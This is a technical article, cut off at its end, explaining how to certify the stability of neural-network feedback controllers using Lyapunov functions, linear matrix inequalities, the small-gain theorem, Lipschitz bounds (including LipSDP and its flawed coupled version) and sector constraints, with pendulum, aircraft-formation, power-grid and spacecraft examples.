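# Certifying the stability of neural network feedback controllers with quadratic constraints and small-gain tests

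## The feedback loop with a neural policy and what stability means

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a physical system, computes a control input from the measurement and applies it. Engineers traditionally computed the input with a simple formula whose effect they could analyse. Many now use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) or by imitating an existing controller. Such a network can control the system very well, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the system will settle where it should instead of drifting away or oscillating. Stability certification means trying to prove that it will settle. One family of methods uses tools from robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with imprecisely known systems. These methods replace the network with inequalities that it satisfies, then search for a proof of stability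 by convex optimization.

### A pendulum and its policy

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, worked with a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright. The mass is $m = 0.15$ kg, the length $l = 0.5$ m, the friction coefficient $\mu = 0.5$ Nms/rad, and the motor delivers at most 0.7 Nm of torque in either direction. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright and $u$ for the commanded torque, the equation of motion is

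$$ml^2\,\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta - \mu\dot\theta + \mathrm{sat}(u),$$

where $\mathrm{sat}$ cuts the command off at the motor's limit. Without control a small tilt doubles in roughly half a second at these values.

The pendulum with its motor is the *plant*, the thing under control. Its *state* $x = (\theta, \dot\theta)$ is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, fixes everything the plant will do next. The *policy* $\pi$ is the map from state to input, here a network with two layers of 32 neurons each:

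$$u = \pi(x) = W^3\tanh\!\big(W^2\tanh(W^1x)\big).$$

The matrices $W^i$ hold the trained weights, and $\tanh$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at $\pm1$, acts on each entry separately. Yin and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning on a version of the plant that advances in steps of 0.02 seconds. They fixed the biases (additive constants) at zero so that the policy applies no torque when the pendulum is upright and motionless.

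Plant and policy together form the *closed loop*. Most of the theory begins with a linear time-invariant (LTI) plant, one that constant matrices describe:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad u(k) = \pi(x(k)).$$

The pendulum does not quite fit a linear model because of the sine and the torque limit. Yin and colleagues keep the linear part and treat the rest as two more nonlinear components, which they bound with the same kind of inequality they use for the neurons.

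### Equilibrium, stability and gain

An *equilibrium* is a state $x_*$ that the loop maps to itself, so $x_* = Ax_* + B\pi(x_*)$. For the pendulum, it is the origin. The equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (Scholl, 2026) calls this convergence attractivity. Attractivity is local if it holds for all starting states in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and global if it holds for every starting state.

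The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the loop does converge,

$$\mathcal R = \{x_0 : x(k) \to x_* \text{ when } x(0) = x_0\}.$$

For the pendulum, $\mathcal R$ cannot be the whole state space. Gravity exerts a torque of $mgl\sin\theta$, which reaches 0.736 Nm when the rod is horizontal, slightly more than the motor can supply. The motor's maximum torque balances gravity at about 72 degrees. If the pendulum is released at rest a little beyond that angle, it falls whatever the policy commands. Global stability therefore cannot be proved, and a proof of local stability that doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood would be of little use, since the neighbourhood might be a thousandth of a degree wide. An engineer wants a definite set of states that provably lies inside $\mathcal R$.

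The classical tool for this is a *Lyapunov function*, a function $V$ that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, $V(x(k+1)) < V(x(k))$. The idea is modeled on energy in a system with friction. Once $V$ is known, there is no need to compute trajectories, because $V$ decreases along all of them. The usual candidate is a quadratic function, $V(x) = (x-x_*)^\top P(x-x_*)$, with a symmetric matrix $P$. Its level sets are ellipsoids. If $V$ decreases at every point of one such ellipsoid other than the equilibrium, every trajectory that starts inside stays inside and converges to the equilibrium, so the ellipsoid is part of the region of attraction.

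A second notion of stability ignores the state and looks at signals. Call the sum of squares of a signal over time its energy, and let $\|f\|$ be the square root of that energy. The *gain* of a component $F$ is then

$$\|F\| = \sup_{f\neq 0}\frac{\|F(f)\|}{\|f\|},$$

the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, call a loop stable if disturbances of limited energy cause responses whose energy is at most a fixed multiple of it. They also prove that for a general class of differential equations this amounts to the same thing as exponential convergence of the state. The two notions do lend themselves to different uses. Scholl judges the signal-based methods more far-reaching, but points out that Lyapunov arguments still give a regional result when the inequalities behind them hold only near the equilibrium.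 The pendulum needs exactly that.

### What simulation leaves open

Simulation can't test all of the infinitely many starting states, but it can estimate how often the controller fails. Suppose the pendulum ends upright in simulations from ten thousand random states. If the states were drawn independently, the failure probability is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is good evidence about typical starts, but the bound applies only to the distribution from which the states were drawn. It doesn't show which states lead to failure or what happens after the simulation ends.

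In 1949 Mark Aizerman conjectured, incorrectly, that a feedback loop with one nonlinear component is stable if it is stable when that component is replaced by any straight line in the same range of slopes. In some counterexamples, the equilibrium attracts all nearby states, but a sustained oscillation elsewhere in the state space attracts other starting states. Simulations started near the equilibrium will not reveal this oscillation.

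A simulation also covers only the plant model it is run on. *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017), lecture slides from Lund University, includes an example of a servo motor with friction. Simulations show that the system is stable, and a classical criterion proves it. The next question in the slides is what happens if the controller introduces a time delay. Simulation would need a separate batch of runs for each candidate delay, whereas a proof can cover an interval of delays. Megretski and Rantzer argue that formal analysis can complement simulation and experiment by helping to find the parameter combinations that experiments should try.

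Why not just compute the Lyapunov decrease directly? For an LTI plant with the network above, the quantity that must be negative is

$$\big(Ax + B\pi(x)\big)^\top P\,\big(Ax + B\pi(x)\big) - x^\top P x$$

at every $x \neq 0$ in the region of interest. Inside $\pi$ sit 32 hyperbolic tangents whose arguments are weighted sums of 32 others. The expression is neither quadratic nor convex in $x$, and no general formula gives its sign. Evaluating it on a grid is sampling again, at a cost that multiplies with each added state variable. Linearizing the policy at the equilibrium does settle local stability in most cases, but it leaves the size of the region unknown. Yin and colleagues give the same diagnosis: the many layers, neurons and types of activation function (the scalar nonlinearity in each neuron) make classical analysis hard to apply.

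### Why a computer can solve a matrix inequality

With a linear policy $u = Kx$ the difficulty disappears. The loop becomes $x(k+1) = Mx(k)$ with $M = A + BK$, and $V(x) = x^\top Px$ changes in one step by $x^\top(M^\top PM - P)x$. So $V$ is a Lyapunov function exactly when

$$P \succ 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M^\top P M - P \prec 0.$$

The notation $P \succ 0$ means that $P$ is *positive definite*, that is, $x^\top Px$ is positive for every nonzero $x$. This holds when all eigenvalues of $P$ are positive, so we can check the eigenvalues instead of checking each of the infinitely many states.

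The matrix $M$ is known and the unknown $P$ enters linearly, so the condition is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI). For the two states of the pendulum, $P$ has three unknown entries. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ both satisfy the inequalities, so does their average. The set of solutions is therefore convex, and a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. Minimizing a linear objective under such constraints, for instance to make the proven ellipsoid large, is a *semidefinite program* (SDP). Interior-point algorithms, which Nesterov and Nemirovskii extended to these problems in 1988, solve them in polynomial time. For a linear loop, a suitable $P$ exists if and only if the loop is stable, so the test is exact.

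### Proving stability for a larger set

A network breaks the quadratic form, and every test in this family restores it by giving up the exact description of the network. For example, if a neuron has input $v$ and output $w = \tanh(v)$, the output always lies between 0 and $v$, so $w(v - w) \ge 0$. The analyst keeps only this inequality, called a sector bound, and drops the hyperbolic tangent. Many other functions also satisfy the inequality, so the set of behaviours has grown, but a quadratic inequality now describes the whole set. A cruder option ignores the inside of the network and keeps only a bound on how steeply its output can change. With either description, the analyst then looks for a proof that covers every member of the enlarged set, which includes the actual network.

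A loop with a single state shows the mechanism. Let the plant be $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k)$ and the policy $u = -\tanh(x)$, write $w$ for $\tanh(x)$, and try $V(x) = x^2$. In one step $V$ changes by

$$(0.5x - w)^2 - x^2 = -0.75x^2 - xw + w^2.$$

If $x$ and $w$ were unrelated this could be positive; $x = 0$ and $w = 1$ gives $+1$. They are related, however, by $w(x-w) \ge 0$. Adding 2.5 times that nonnegative quantity yields

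$$\underbrace{-0.75x^2 - xw + w^2}_{\text{change in }V} + 2.5\,w(x-w) = -0.75(x-w)^2 - 0.75w^2.$$

The right-hand side is negative unless $x$ and $w$ are both zero. Since the added term is never negative, the change in $V$ must be negative too, and the loop is globally stable. The number 2.5 is a *multiplier*, and it enters the condition linearly, as the coefficient of $V$ does. With more states and neurons, the search for the multipliers and the coefficients of $V$ together can therefore still be written as an LMI.

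The argument did not depend on the formula for $\tanh$, so it holds for any policy $u = -w$ whose $w$ stays between 0 and $x$, even one that changes from step to step. Scholl uses the same principle in her continuous-time analysis. She looks for a $V$ whose rate of change is at most minus the quadratic expression that defines the bound, and that one function then works for every nonlinearity within the bound.

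The test can prove stability but not instability. If the solver finds a Lyapunov function and multipliers, the loop is stable, provided that the plant model is right and the numerical solution really satisfies the inequalities. If the solver finds nothing, the loop may be unstable, or it may be stable but the constraints used to describe the policy also allow another function that would destabilize it. For their own test, Megretski and Rantzer state that when no combination of the listed constraints gives a proof, some bounded component satisfies all of those constraints and destabilizes the loop, though it need not resemble the real component.

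A worked example shows how much a stability test's result can depend on how the nonlinearity is described. The example is a feedback loop with a third-order plant, a saturating actuator and an adjustable feedback gain $k$. The circle criterion, which uses little more than the fact that the saturation curve lies between two lines, proves stability for $k$ up to about 8.12. The Popov criterion allows a richer family of constraints and proves stability up to 8.90. A third test, due to Zames and Falb, also uses the fact that the saturation is monotone and odd, and it proves stability for every positive $k$. At $k = 10$, the loop is therefore stable, but the first two tests cannot prove it.

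Researchers call the gap between what is provable and what is true *conservatism*. The Berkeley thesis *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers* tries to narrow this gap by using quadratic constraints only for the uncertain parts of the plant and checking the known nonlinearities without over-approximation. The check uses a branch-and-bound search, which splits the problem into smaller cases.

### From Lur'e's problem to neural policies

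The mathematics is much older than its use on neural networks. In 1944 Lur'e and Postnikov, in the Soviet Union, asked when a control loop with a linear plant and one nonlinear component, typically the actuator, is stable. They wanted to establish stability for a wide range of nonlinearities at once, a property called absolute stability, as *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) recounts. They worked out the resulting inequalities by hand, which limited them to two or three states. Popov's solution of 1960 led to criteria that could be checked on a plot of the plant's frequency response. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) sought conditions on the open loop without first assuming that any part of it was linear or constant in time. This work produced the small-gain theorem,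 under which a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below one. In the 1970s Yakubovich introduced integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), quadratic inequalities that hold for signals summed over time but not necessarily at each instant. Megretski and Rantzer showed in their 1995 report that many of the earlier criteria are special cases of one IQC theorem, and that the search for multipliers is an LMI. The journal version, *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997), became the standard reference.

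In the 1990s, Suykens and colleagues described neural networks as linear maps alternating with sector-bounded functions, which made a feedback loop containing one a case of Lur'e's problem. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) cites two early papers by Hittle, Delnero and their co-workers that combined reinforcement learning with stability tests, one of them using IQCs for recurrent networks. Interest revived with deep reinforcement learning. *Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (2018) used an SDP to compute bounds on a policy's partial derivatives that guarantee the loop is stable. Over the next two years, other groups applied quadratic constraints to individual activation functions, first to enclose a network's possible outputs and to bound its Lipschitz constant (the steepest rate at which its output can change), then to predict where a controlled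 system can go in a finite time. Yin and colleagues combined such constraints with a quadratic Lyapunov function in an SDP that returns an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop provably converges.

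## The small-gain test and Lipschitz bounds on the policy

The small-gain theorem gives the simplest stability test for a loop with a neural policy. The test multiplies the plant's gain by an upper bound on the policy's gain. If the product is below one, a signal shrinks each time it travels around the loop, so the loop is stable. Once the bound is available, the test takes little computation because it uses no other information about the network. For the same reason, it fails to certify many stable loops.

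### The theorem and its proof

Let the plant $G$ turn an input signal $u$ into a measured signal $y$, and let an external signal $e$, such as a disturbance or exploration noise, add to the policy's output:

$$y = G(u), \qquad u = \pi(y) + e.$$

Suppose the plant has gain $g$ and the policy has gain $\ell$. Nobody knows in advance that the signals in the loop have finite energy, since that is what the proof has to establish. The argument therefore starts with $\|u\|_K$, the square root of the energy up to step $K$, which is always finite. If the plant starts away from rest, its output also contains a response to the initial state. For a stable LTI plant this response has finite energy; call its square root $\beta$. Then

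$$\|u\|_K \le \|e\|_K + \ell\,\|y\|_K, \qquad \|y\|_K \le g\,\|u\|_K + \beta.$$

Putting the second inequality into the first gives $\|u\|_K \le \|e\|_K + \ell\beta + g\ell\,\|u\|_K$. If $g\ell < 1$, the last term can move to the left-hand side:

$$\|u\|_K \le \frac{\|e\|_K + \ell\beta}{1 - g\ell}.$$

If $e$ has finite energy, the right-hand side stays below the same fixed number for every $K$. So $u$ and $y$ have finite energy, which proves the theorem. If the policy reads the whole state and $e$ is zero, the sum of all $|x(k)|^2$ is finite, so $x(k)$ converges to zero from every starting state.

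To apply the theorem one needs a bound on the policy's gain, and a Lipschitz constant supplies it. A policy has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ if

$$|\pi(x) - \pi(x')| \le L\,|x - x'| \quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

If the policy outputs zero when its input is zero, setting $x' = 0$ in the Lipschitz inequality $|\pi(x) - \pi(x')| \le L|x - x'|$ gives $|\pi(x)| \le L|x|$ at every step. Squaring this bound and summing over time shows that the policy's gain is at most $L$.

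Trained networks usually have biases, so their output at zero need not be zero. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the difference between two trajectories, where the biases cancel. The test then proves that any two trajectories approach each other. For a fixed LTI plant and a fixed policy, this also implies that an equilibrium exists, because the one-step map is a contraction. The paper gives a counterexample for loops with an additional time-varying component, in which the trajectories approach each other but never settle at a point.

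### What the test gives away in a loop with one state

Take the plant from the previous section with an adjustable policy,

$$x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad u = -c\tanh(x), \qquad c > 0.$$

With $x(0) = 0$, the plant equation gives $\|x\| \le 0.5\|x\| + \|u\|$, so $\|x\| \le 2\|u\|$. Under a constant input $u$, the state settles at $2u$, so a long enough constant input brings $\|x\|/\|u\|$ arbitrarily close to 2, and the plant's gain is 2. The steepest slope of $c\tanh$ is $c$, so the policy's Lipschitz constant is $c$. The small-gain condition $2c < 1$ therefore proves stability for $c < 0.5$.

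The true limit, $c = 1.5$, is three times as large. For $x \ne 0$ the next state is $x$ multiplied by $0.5 - c\tanh(x)/x$. Since $\tanh(x)/x$ lies between 0 and 1, this factor lies between $0.5 - c$ and $0.5$, and its magnitude is below one for every $c$ below 1.5. Beyond 1.5 the policy overcorrects. At $c = 2$, for example, the state can alternate between about $1.03$ and $-1.03$ forever.

The missing factor of three comes from the sign of the feedback. The policies $-c\tanh(x)$ and $+c\tanh(x)$ have the same Lipschitz constant, so the constant alone cannot be used to tell whether a policy pushes the state back toward the origin or away from it. With the plus sign, the loop becomes unstable just above $c = 0.5$. The small-gain limit is therefore exact for the set of all policies with that Lipschitz constant, but conservative for the particular policy $-c\tanh(x)$.

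The larger set also includes policies that act on delayed measurements. A delay leaves the energy of a signal unchanged, so the proof for $c < 0.5$ still holds if measurements reach the policy any fixed number of steps late. For long delays, the true limit on $c$ falls towards 0.5.

One can also write the small-gain test as an LMI. For an LTI plant whose full state the policy reads, Wang and colleagues give a condition equivalent to

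$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top PA - P + I & A^\top PB \\ B^\top PA & B^\top PB - L^{-2}I \end{bmatrix} \prec 0, \qquad P \succ 0.$$

With $V = x^\top Px$ and $w = \pi(x)$, multiplying the LMI's matrix on both sides by the vector $(x, w)$ shows that the sum of the change in $V$ and $|x|^2 - |w|^2/L^2$ is negative. The Lipschitz bound makes $|x|^2 - |w|^2/L^2$ nonnegative, so $V$ decreases. In the scalar loop, $P = 2$ satisfies the LMI for every $c$ below 0.5, and no $P$ satisfies it for any $c$ above 0.5. The matrix has one row per state and one per control input, regardless of the network's depth.

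### Unstable plants

An unstable plant has infinite gain, so no policy passes the test, however small its Lipschitz constant. The upper left block of the LMI imposes the same restriction. It requires $A^\top PA - P \prec -I$, which is possible only if the plant is stable without control. The restriction arises because the policy that always outputs zero satisfies every Lipschitz bound, so the proof must also cover the uncontrolled plant.

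The remedy is to stabilize the plant with a linear controller and to count that controller as part of the plant. With $u = Kx + \pi(x)$ the loop becomes

$$x(k+1) = (A + BK)\,x(k) + B\,\pi(x(k)),$$

and the small-gain test applies to the stable matrix $A + BK$. For instance, the plant $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k)$ is unstable. A linear term $-0.7x$ turns it into the plant of the scalar example, and a network with Lipschitz constant below 0.5 may then act on top of it.

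One can instead split an existing network into a linear term and a remainder, $\pi(x) = Kx + r(x)$, and apply the small-gain test to $r$. This can help a great deal when the plant is stable. In the scalar loop, subtracting $-\tfrac{c}{2}x$ from the policy leaves a remainder with slopes between $-c/2$ and $c/2$. With the linear term absorbed, the plant has gain $1/(1 - |0.5 - c/2|)$, and the small-gain condition now holds for every $c$ below 1.5. The sector test in the next section reaches the same limit without choosing a split by hand.

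For an unstable plant, the split cannot give a global proof if the network's output levels off, as it does with $\tanh$ neurons. Far from the origin, the remainder then behaves like $-Kx$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least the norm of $K$. A test that allows this Lipschitz constant must also cover the remainder $-Kx$, which cancels the linear term and restores the unstable plant, so the test fails. In the published examples below, the linear controller is therefore implemented alongside the network, which only improves on it.

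### From the product of norms to a semidefinite program

The test can certify more controllers when the bound on $L$ is tighter. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) recall in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, so in practice one computes an upper bound. The traditional bound is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix $W$ stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|$, which is its largest singular value, and an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 does not stretch differences. For a network with one hidden layer, $\pi(x) = W^2\phi(W^1x + b^1) + b^2$, this gives $L \le \|W^2\|\,\|W^1\|$. This bound takes almost no time to compute, but it is often loose because it assumes that both matrices stretch the same direction most.

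Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the product by an SDP that they named LipSDP. They had stability analysis in mind as one application, alongside the robustness of image classifiers. The derivation compares two inputs. Let $\Delta x$ be their difference, $\Delta v = W^1\Delta x$ the resulting difference in what the neurons receive, and $\Delta w$ the difference in what the neurons put out. If every chord of the activation function has a slope between 0 and 1, each neuron $i$ satisfies

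$$\Delta w_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0.$$

Multiply each of these inequalities by a weight $2t_i \ge 0$ and add them up, with the weights $t_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $T$. The goal is to show that $|W^2\Delta w|^2 \le \rho\,|\Delta x|^2$. It is enough that

$$|W^2\Delta w|^2 - \rho\,|\Delta x|^2 + 2\,\Delta w^\top T\,(W^1\Delta x - \Delta w) \le 0$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$, because the last term on the left is nonnegative for the real network. In matrix form the condition is

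$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{1\top}T \\ TW^1 & W^{2\top}W^2 - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that no vector makes the quadratic form positive. The unknowns $\rho$ and $T$ enter linearly. Minimizing $\rho$ is therefore an SDP, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid Lipschitz bound. With more layers the derivation adds one weighted sum per layer, and the matrix gains a row for every neuron.

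*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that a solution always exists. The choice $T = \|W^2\|^2 I$ satisfies the inequality with $\rho = \|W^1\|^2\|W^2\|^2$, the square of the product bound. For one hidden layer, the SDP bound is therefore never worse than the product of the norms.

A network with two neurons shows how much better it can be. Let

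$$W^1 = \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{bmatrix}1 & -1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. In the SDP take unit multipliers, $T = I$. Writing $s$ for $\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2$, the quadratic form becomes

$$-\rho\,\Delta x^2 + 2s\,\Delta x - s^2 = (1 - \rho)\,\Delta x^2 - (s - \Delta x)^2.$$

It is never positive once $\rho \ge 1$, so the SDP gives a bound of 1, and no other diagonal $T$ gives a smaller one. If the biases are zero, both neurons compute $\phi(x)$ and the output is $\phi(x) - \phi(x) = 0$, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

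The SDP's bound of 1 is the best possible for these weights when the biases are unknown. The derivation takes differences, which cancel the biases, so the bound must hold for every choice of them. If both neurons are hyperbolic tangents, one with bias $-1$ and the other with bias $+1$, the network's steepest slope is about 0.93, and it approaches 1 as the biases move further apart.

The choice of Lipschitz bound can decide whether the small-gain test succeeds. Suppose a policy consists of this network with its output scaled by 0.4, and the plant has gain 2. The product bound gives a loop gain of 1.6, so the test is inconclusive. The SDP bound reduces this to 0.8, which is below 1 and therefore proves stability.

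Fazlyab and colleagues found that the version with one multiplier per neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods on handwritten-digit classifiers with five hidden layers. That version took about 12 minutes for a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each, but only after they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Later solvers are much faster. A policy with 64 neurons, like the pendulum's, is far smaller than these networks.

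### The error in the coupled version

The 2019 paper offered three versions of the SDP: one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or additional multipliers that couple pairs of neurons. The coupled version, which the paper presented as the most accurate, is wrong. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) gave a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* and kept only the diagonal multipliers.

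The coupled version can fail because it also applies the slope bound between different neurons $i$ and $j$. Sharing an activation function guarantees the bound for two points on the same curve, but a Lipschitz bound compares *changes*, and two neurons can start at different points on the curve. Pauli and colleagues give an example with two ReLU neurons (a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise). The first neuron's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and its output does not change. The second neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1. The changes in input differ by $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and the changes in output by $0 - 1 = -1$, so the ratio is $-2$, although the coupled constraint requires it to lie between 0 and 1.

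The consequences are visible in the network with two neurons. The coupled version permits the multiplier

$$T = \begin{bmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{bmatrix},$$

for which $TW^1 = 0$ and $W^{2\top}W^2 - 2T = -T$. The matrix inequality then holds for every positive $\rho$, however small, so the "proven" Lipschitz bound is zero. With zero biases that happens to be the truth. With biases of $-1$ and $1$ it is false, since the true constant is about 0.93. This second network is, up to signs and a constant, the counterexample that Pauli and colleagues published; its output resembles a cosine.

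This kind of error is worse for a stability proof than a loose bound, because a Lipschitz bound that is too small can certify an unstable loop. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the coupled bounds in their original experiments almost coincided with a simple lower bound, and took this as a sign of accuracy, but an invalid method that returns bounds that are too small would produce the same result. Their comparison with earlier methods is still valid because it used diagonal multipliers.

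*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP with diagonal multipliers only, but the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still states the theorem with the original, larger set of multipliers. Anyone who implements the method from a secondary source should check that $T$ is diagonal.

### Bounding each partial derivative separately

Even an exact Lipschitz constant treats all directions alike. A policy with several inputs and outputs may react strongly to one measurement, weakly to another and not at all to a third. *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, by Jin and Lavaei, keeps this information by bounding every partial derivative of the policy separately:

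$$\underline\xi_{ij} \le \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial x_j} \le \overline\xi_{ij}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, the function $\big(\tanh(0.5x_1) - ax_1,\ \sin x_2\big)$, with an unknown $a$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, has Lipschitz constant 1. Separate bounds on the partial derivatives also show that the first output depends only on $x_1$, with slopes between $-0.1$ and $0.6$, and the second only on $x_2$, with slopes between $-1$ and $1$.

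To turn the bounds into quadratic inequalities, Jin and Lavaei split each output of the policy into one contribution per input, $\pi_i(x) = \sum_j q_{ij}$. They obtain the contributions by changing the coordinates from zero to their actual values one at a time. By the mean value theorem, $q_{ij}$ then equals $x_j$ times some number between $\underline\xi_{ij}$ and $\overline\xi_{ij}$. For a policy with zero output at zero, this gives

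$$(q_{ij} - \underline\xi_{ij}x_j)(\overline\xi_{ij}x_j - q_{ij}) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every pair } (i,j).$$

Each of these inequalities receives its own multiplier $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$. The theorem is about a stable LTI plant in continuous time, $\dot x = Ax + B(\pi(x) + e)$. Suppose there are a matrix $P \succeq 0$, multipliers $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ and a number $\gamma > 0$ such that, for all nonzero combinations of $x$, $q$ and $e$,

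$$\dot V + \sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,(q_{ij} - \underline\xi_{ij}x_j)(\overline\xi_{ij}x_j - q_{ij}) < \gamma\,|e|^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma}|x|^2, \qquad V = x^\top Px.$$

Then the gain from $e$ to $x$ is at most $\gamma$. The proof drops the sum, which is nonnegative, and integrates over time. For a fixed $\gamma$ the condition is an LMI, so one solves it for a series of values of $\gamma$. A second theorem allows the plant to have a nonlinear part if that part satisfies an integral quadratic constraint.

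The condition does not depend on the network's weights, so the same certificate covers a policy that changes while it learns, as long as its partial derivatives stay within the bounds at all times. Earlier methods that used integral quadratic constraints on small networks had to recompute a region of safe weights at every learning step.

There is also a partial converse. If the loop is stable when arbitrary bounded components within the same limits replace the contributions $q_{ij}$, the LMI has a solution. The test's conservatism therefore comes from treating the contributions as unrelated, when a single network produces them all.

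### Aircraft in formation and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei tried the method on two simulated tasks in which several controllers act on local information. In the first, four aircraft must keep a set distance, and each can measure only the relative distance to its neighbours. The linearized formation is not stable because it has an eigenvalue at zero, so a linear controller first had to move that eigenvalue into the stable range. In the second, the generators of the New England test grid, a standard 39-node model, adjust their mechanical power to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance. Again, a linear controller stabilizes the system, and neural networks trained by reinforcement learning then improve performance.

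The table shows the largest Lipschitz constant for which each description of the policy led to a proof.

| Information about the policy | Flight formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| One Lipschitz constant | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller uses | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the usual sign of each partial derivative | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The second row relies on the controller's architecture. If a controller does not receive a measurement, its partial derivative with respect to that measurement is zero. The aircraft policies stayed below 1.2 throughout training, so their certificate requires nothing more.

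The third row has a weaker basis. During training, the experimenters noticed that many of the policies' partial derivatives kept the same sign, apart from a small margin, and they built this observation into the bounds. Values observed along trajectories do not prove that a derivative has that sign at every state, and the rescaling step used in training limited the Lipschitz constant but did not enforce the signs. The values 2.5 and 1.1 therefore depend on unverified bounds.

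The inequality for the plant's nonlinear part holds only for aircraft angles up to 90 degrees and, in the grid, for phase differences up to 60 degrees. The theorem does not prove that trajectories stay inside those ranges, which is why the regional certificates discussed later need an invariant set.

Even with limits on their gradients, the neural policies improved on the linear controllers alone, reducing the cost in a typical run from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. Without the limits, training on the grid first reached slightly better performance. After about 500 iterations, performance deteriorated while the policies' Lipschitz constants kept growing, and the policies eventually destabilized the grid. These 2018 results come from two simulated systems, with averages over three training runs reported for the aircraft, so they show that the method can work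 but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Recent certificates that use Lipschitz bounds

In newer work, the Lipschitz constant of the policy is usually one part of a larger proof. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) requires a bound on how much the next state of a controlled subsystem can change when its current state changes. A change in the state affects the next state directly and also through the policy, so if the plant's update has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and the policy $L_\pi$, the closed loop's constant is at most $L_f(1 + L_\pi)$. This bound, which may well exceed one, is used to extend a verification result to nearby points or models, not as a stability test.

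*ContractionPPO* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning for robot locomotion. It bounds the rate at which neighbouring trajectories converge, using a distance learned by a second network. Training limits the Lipschitz constants of both the policy and this second network. These limits, together with bounds on the robot's dynamics, give an explicit bound on the convergence rate. If that bound guarantees convergence throughout a region, the loop is exponentially stable there.

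*Neural-ESO* (2026) uses a literal small-gain condition. It combines a neural network with an observer, a component that estimates unmeasured quantities. The controller and the observer disturb each other, and the proof requires that each dissipates more energy than it receives from the other. A smaller Lipschitz constant for the network weakens this coupling, so both can use lower feedback gains. The proof shows that the errors end up within a bounded range, which is weaker than asymptotic stability because they need not vanish.

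Wang and colleagues address the weakness of the test itself. They describe the network by a general quadratic inequality between its input $\xi$ and output $w$, which for differences between two trajectories reads

$$\Delta\xi^\top Y_1\,\Delta\xi + 2\,\Delta\xi^\top Y_3\,\Delta w + \Delta w^\top Y_2\,\Delta w \le 0.$$

The Lipschitz bound is the special case $Y_1 = -I$, $Y_3 = 0$, $Y_2 = L^{-2}I$. The algorithm also adjusts the matrices, including $Y_3$, alternating between this step and solving the plant's LMI. The cross term with $Y_3$ can express whether the output acts in the same direction as the input or against it, which is the information the scalar example lacked.

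The test case is a model of a spacecraft that docks with another. A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard optimal linear controller, stabilizes the craft and is treated as part of the plant. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction, and each thruster's force may be off by up to 5 percent. The tests bound the gain from thrust disturbances to the craft's position and velocity. An SDP that keeps a separate inequality for every neuron proves a gain of at most 1.15. The small-gain test proves 1.79 with the best available Lipschitz bound and up to 2.10 with bounds that take less computation. The adjustable matrices describe the network in only slightly more detail than a single number, but they lower the bound to 1.23. Most of the small-gain test's excess on this loop therefore came from reducing the network to one number. The correction network was made for this comparison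 and does not come from a real docking controller, so the results compare the tests but don't show whether the network is useful.

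## Sector bounds on activations and the matrix inequality test

The small-gain test reduces the whole policy to one number, its Lipschitz constant, while the sector test keeps every weight of the network and replaces only each activation function with a quadratic inequality. For the plant $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k)$ with the policy $u = -c\tanh(x)$, the small-gain test certifies stability only up to $c = 0.5$, while the sector test certifies it up to the true limit of 1.5. But the matrix in the sector test grows by one row for every neuron.

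### Separating the activations from the weights

Take a policy with two hidden layers. Let $v^i$ be the vector that enters the neurons of layer $i$ and $w^i$ the vector that leaves them:

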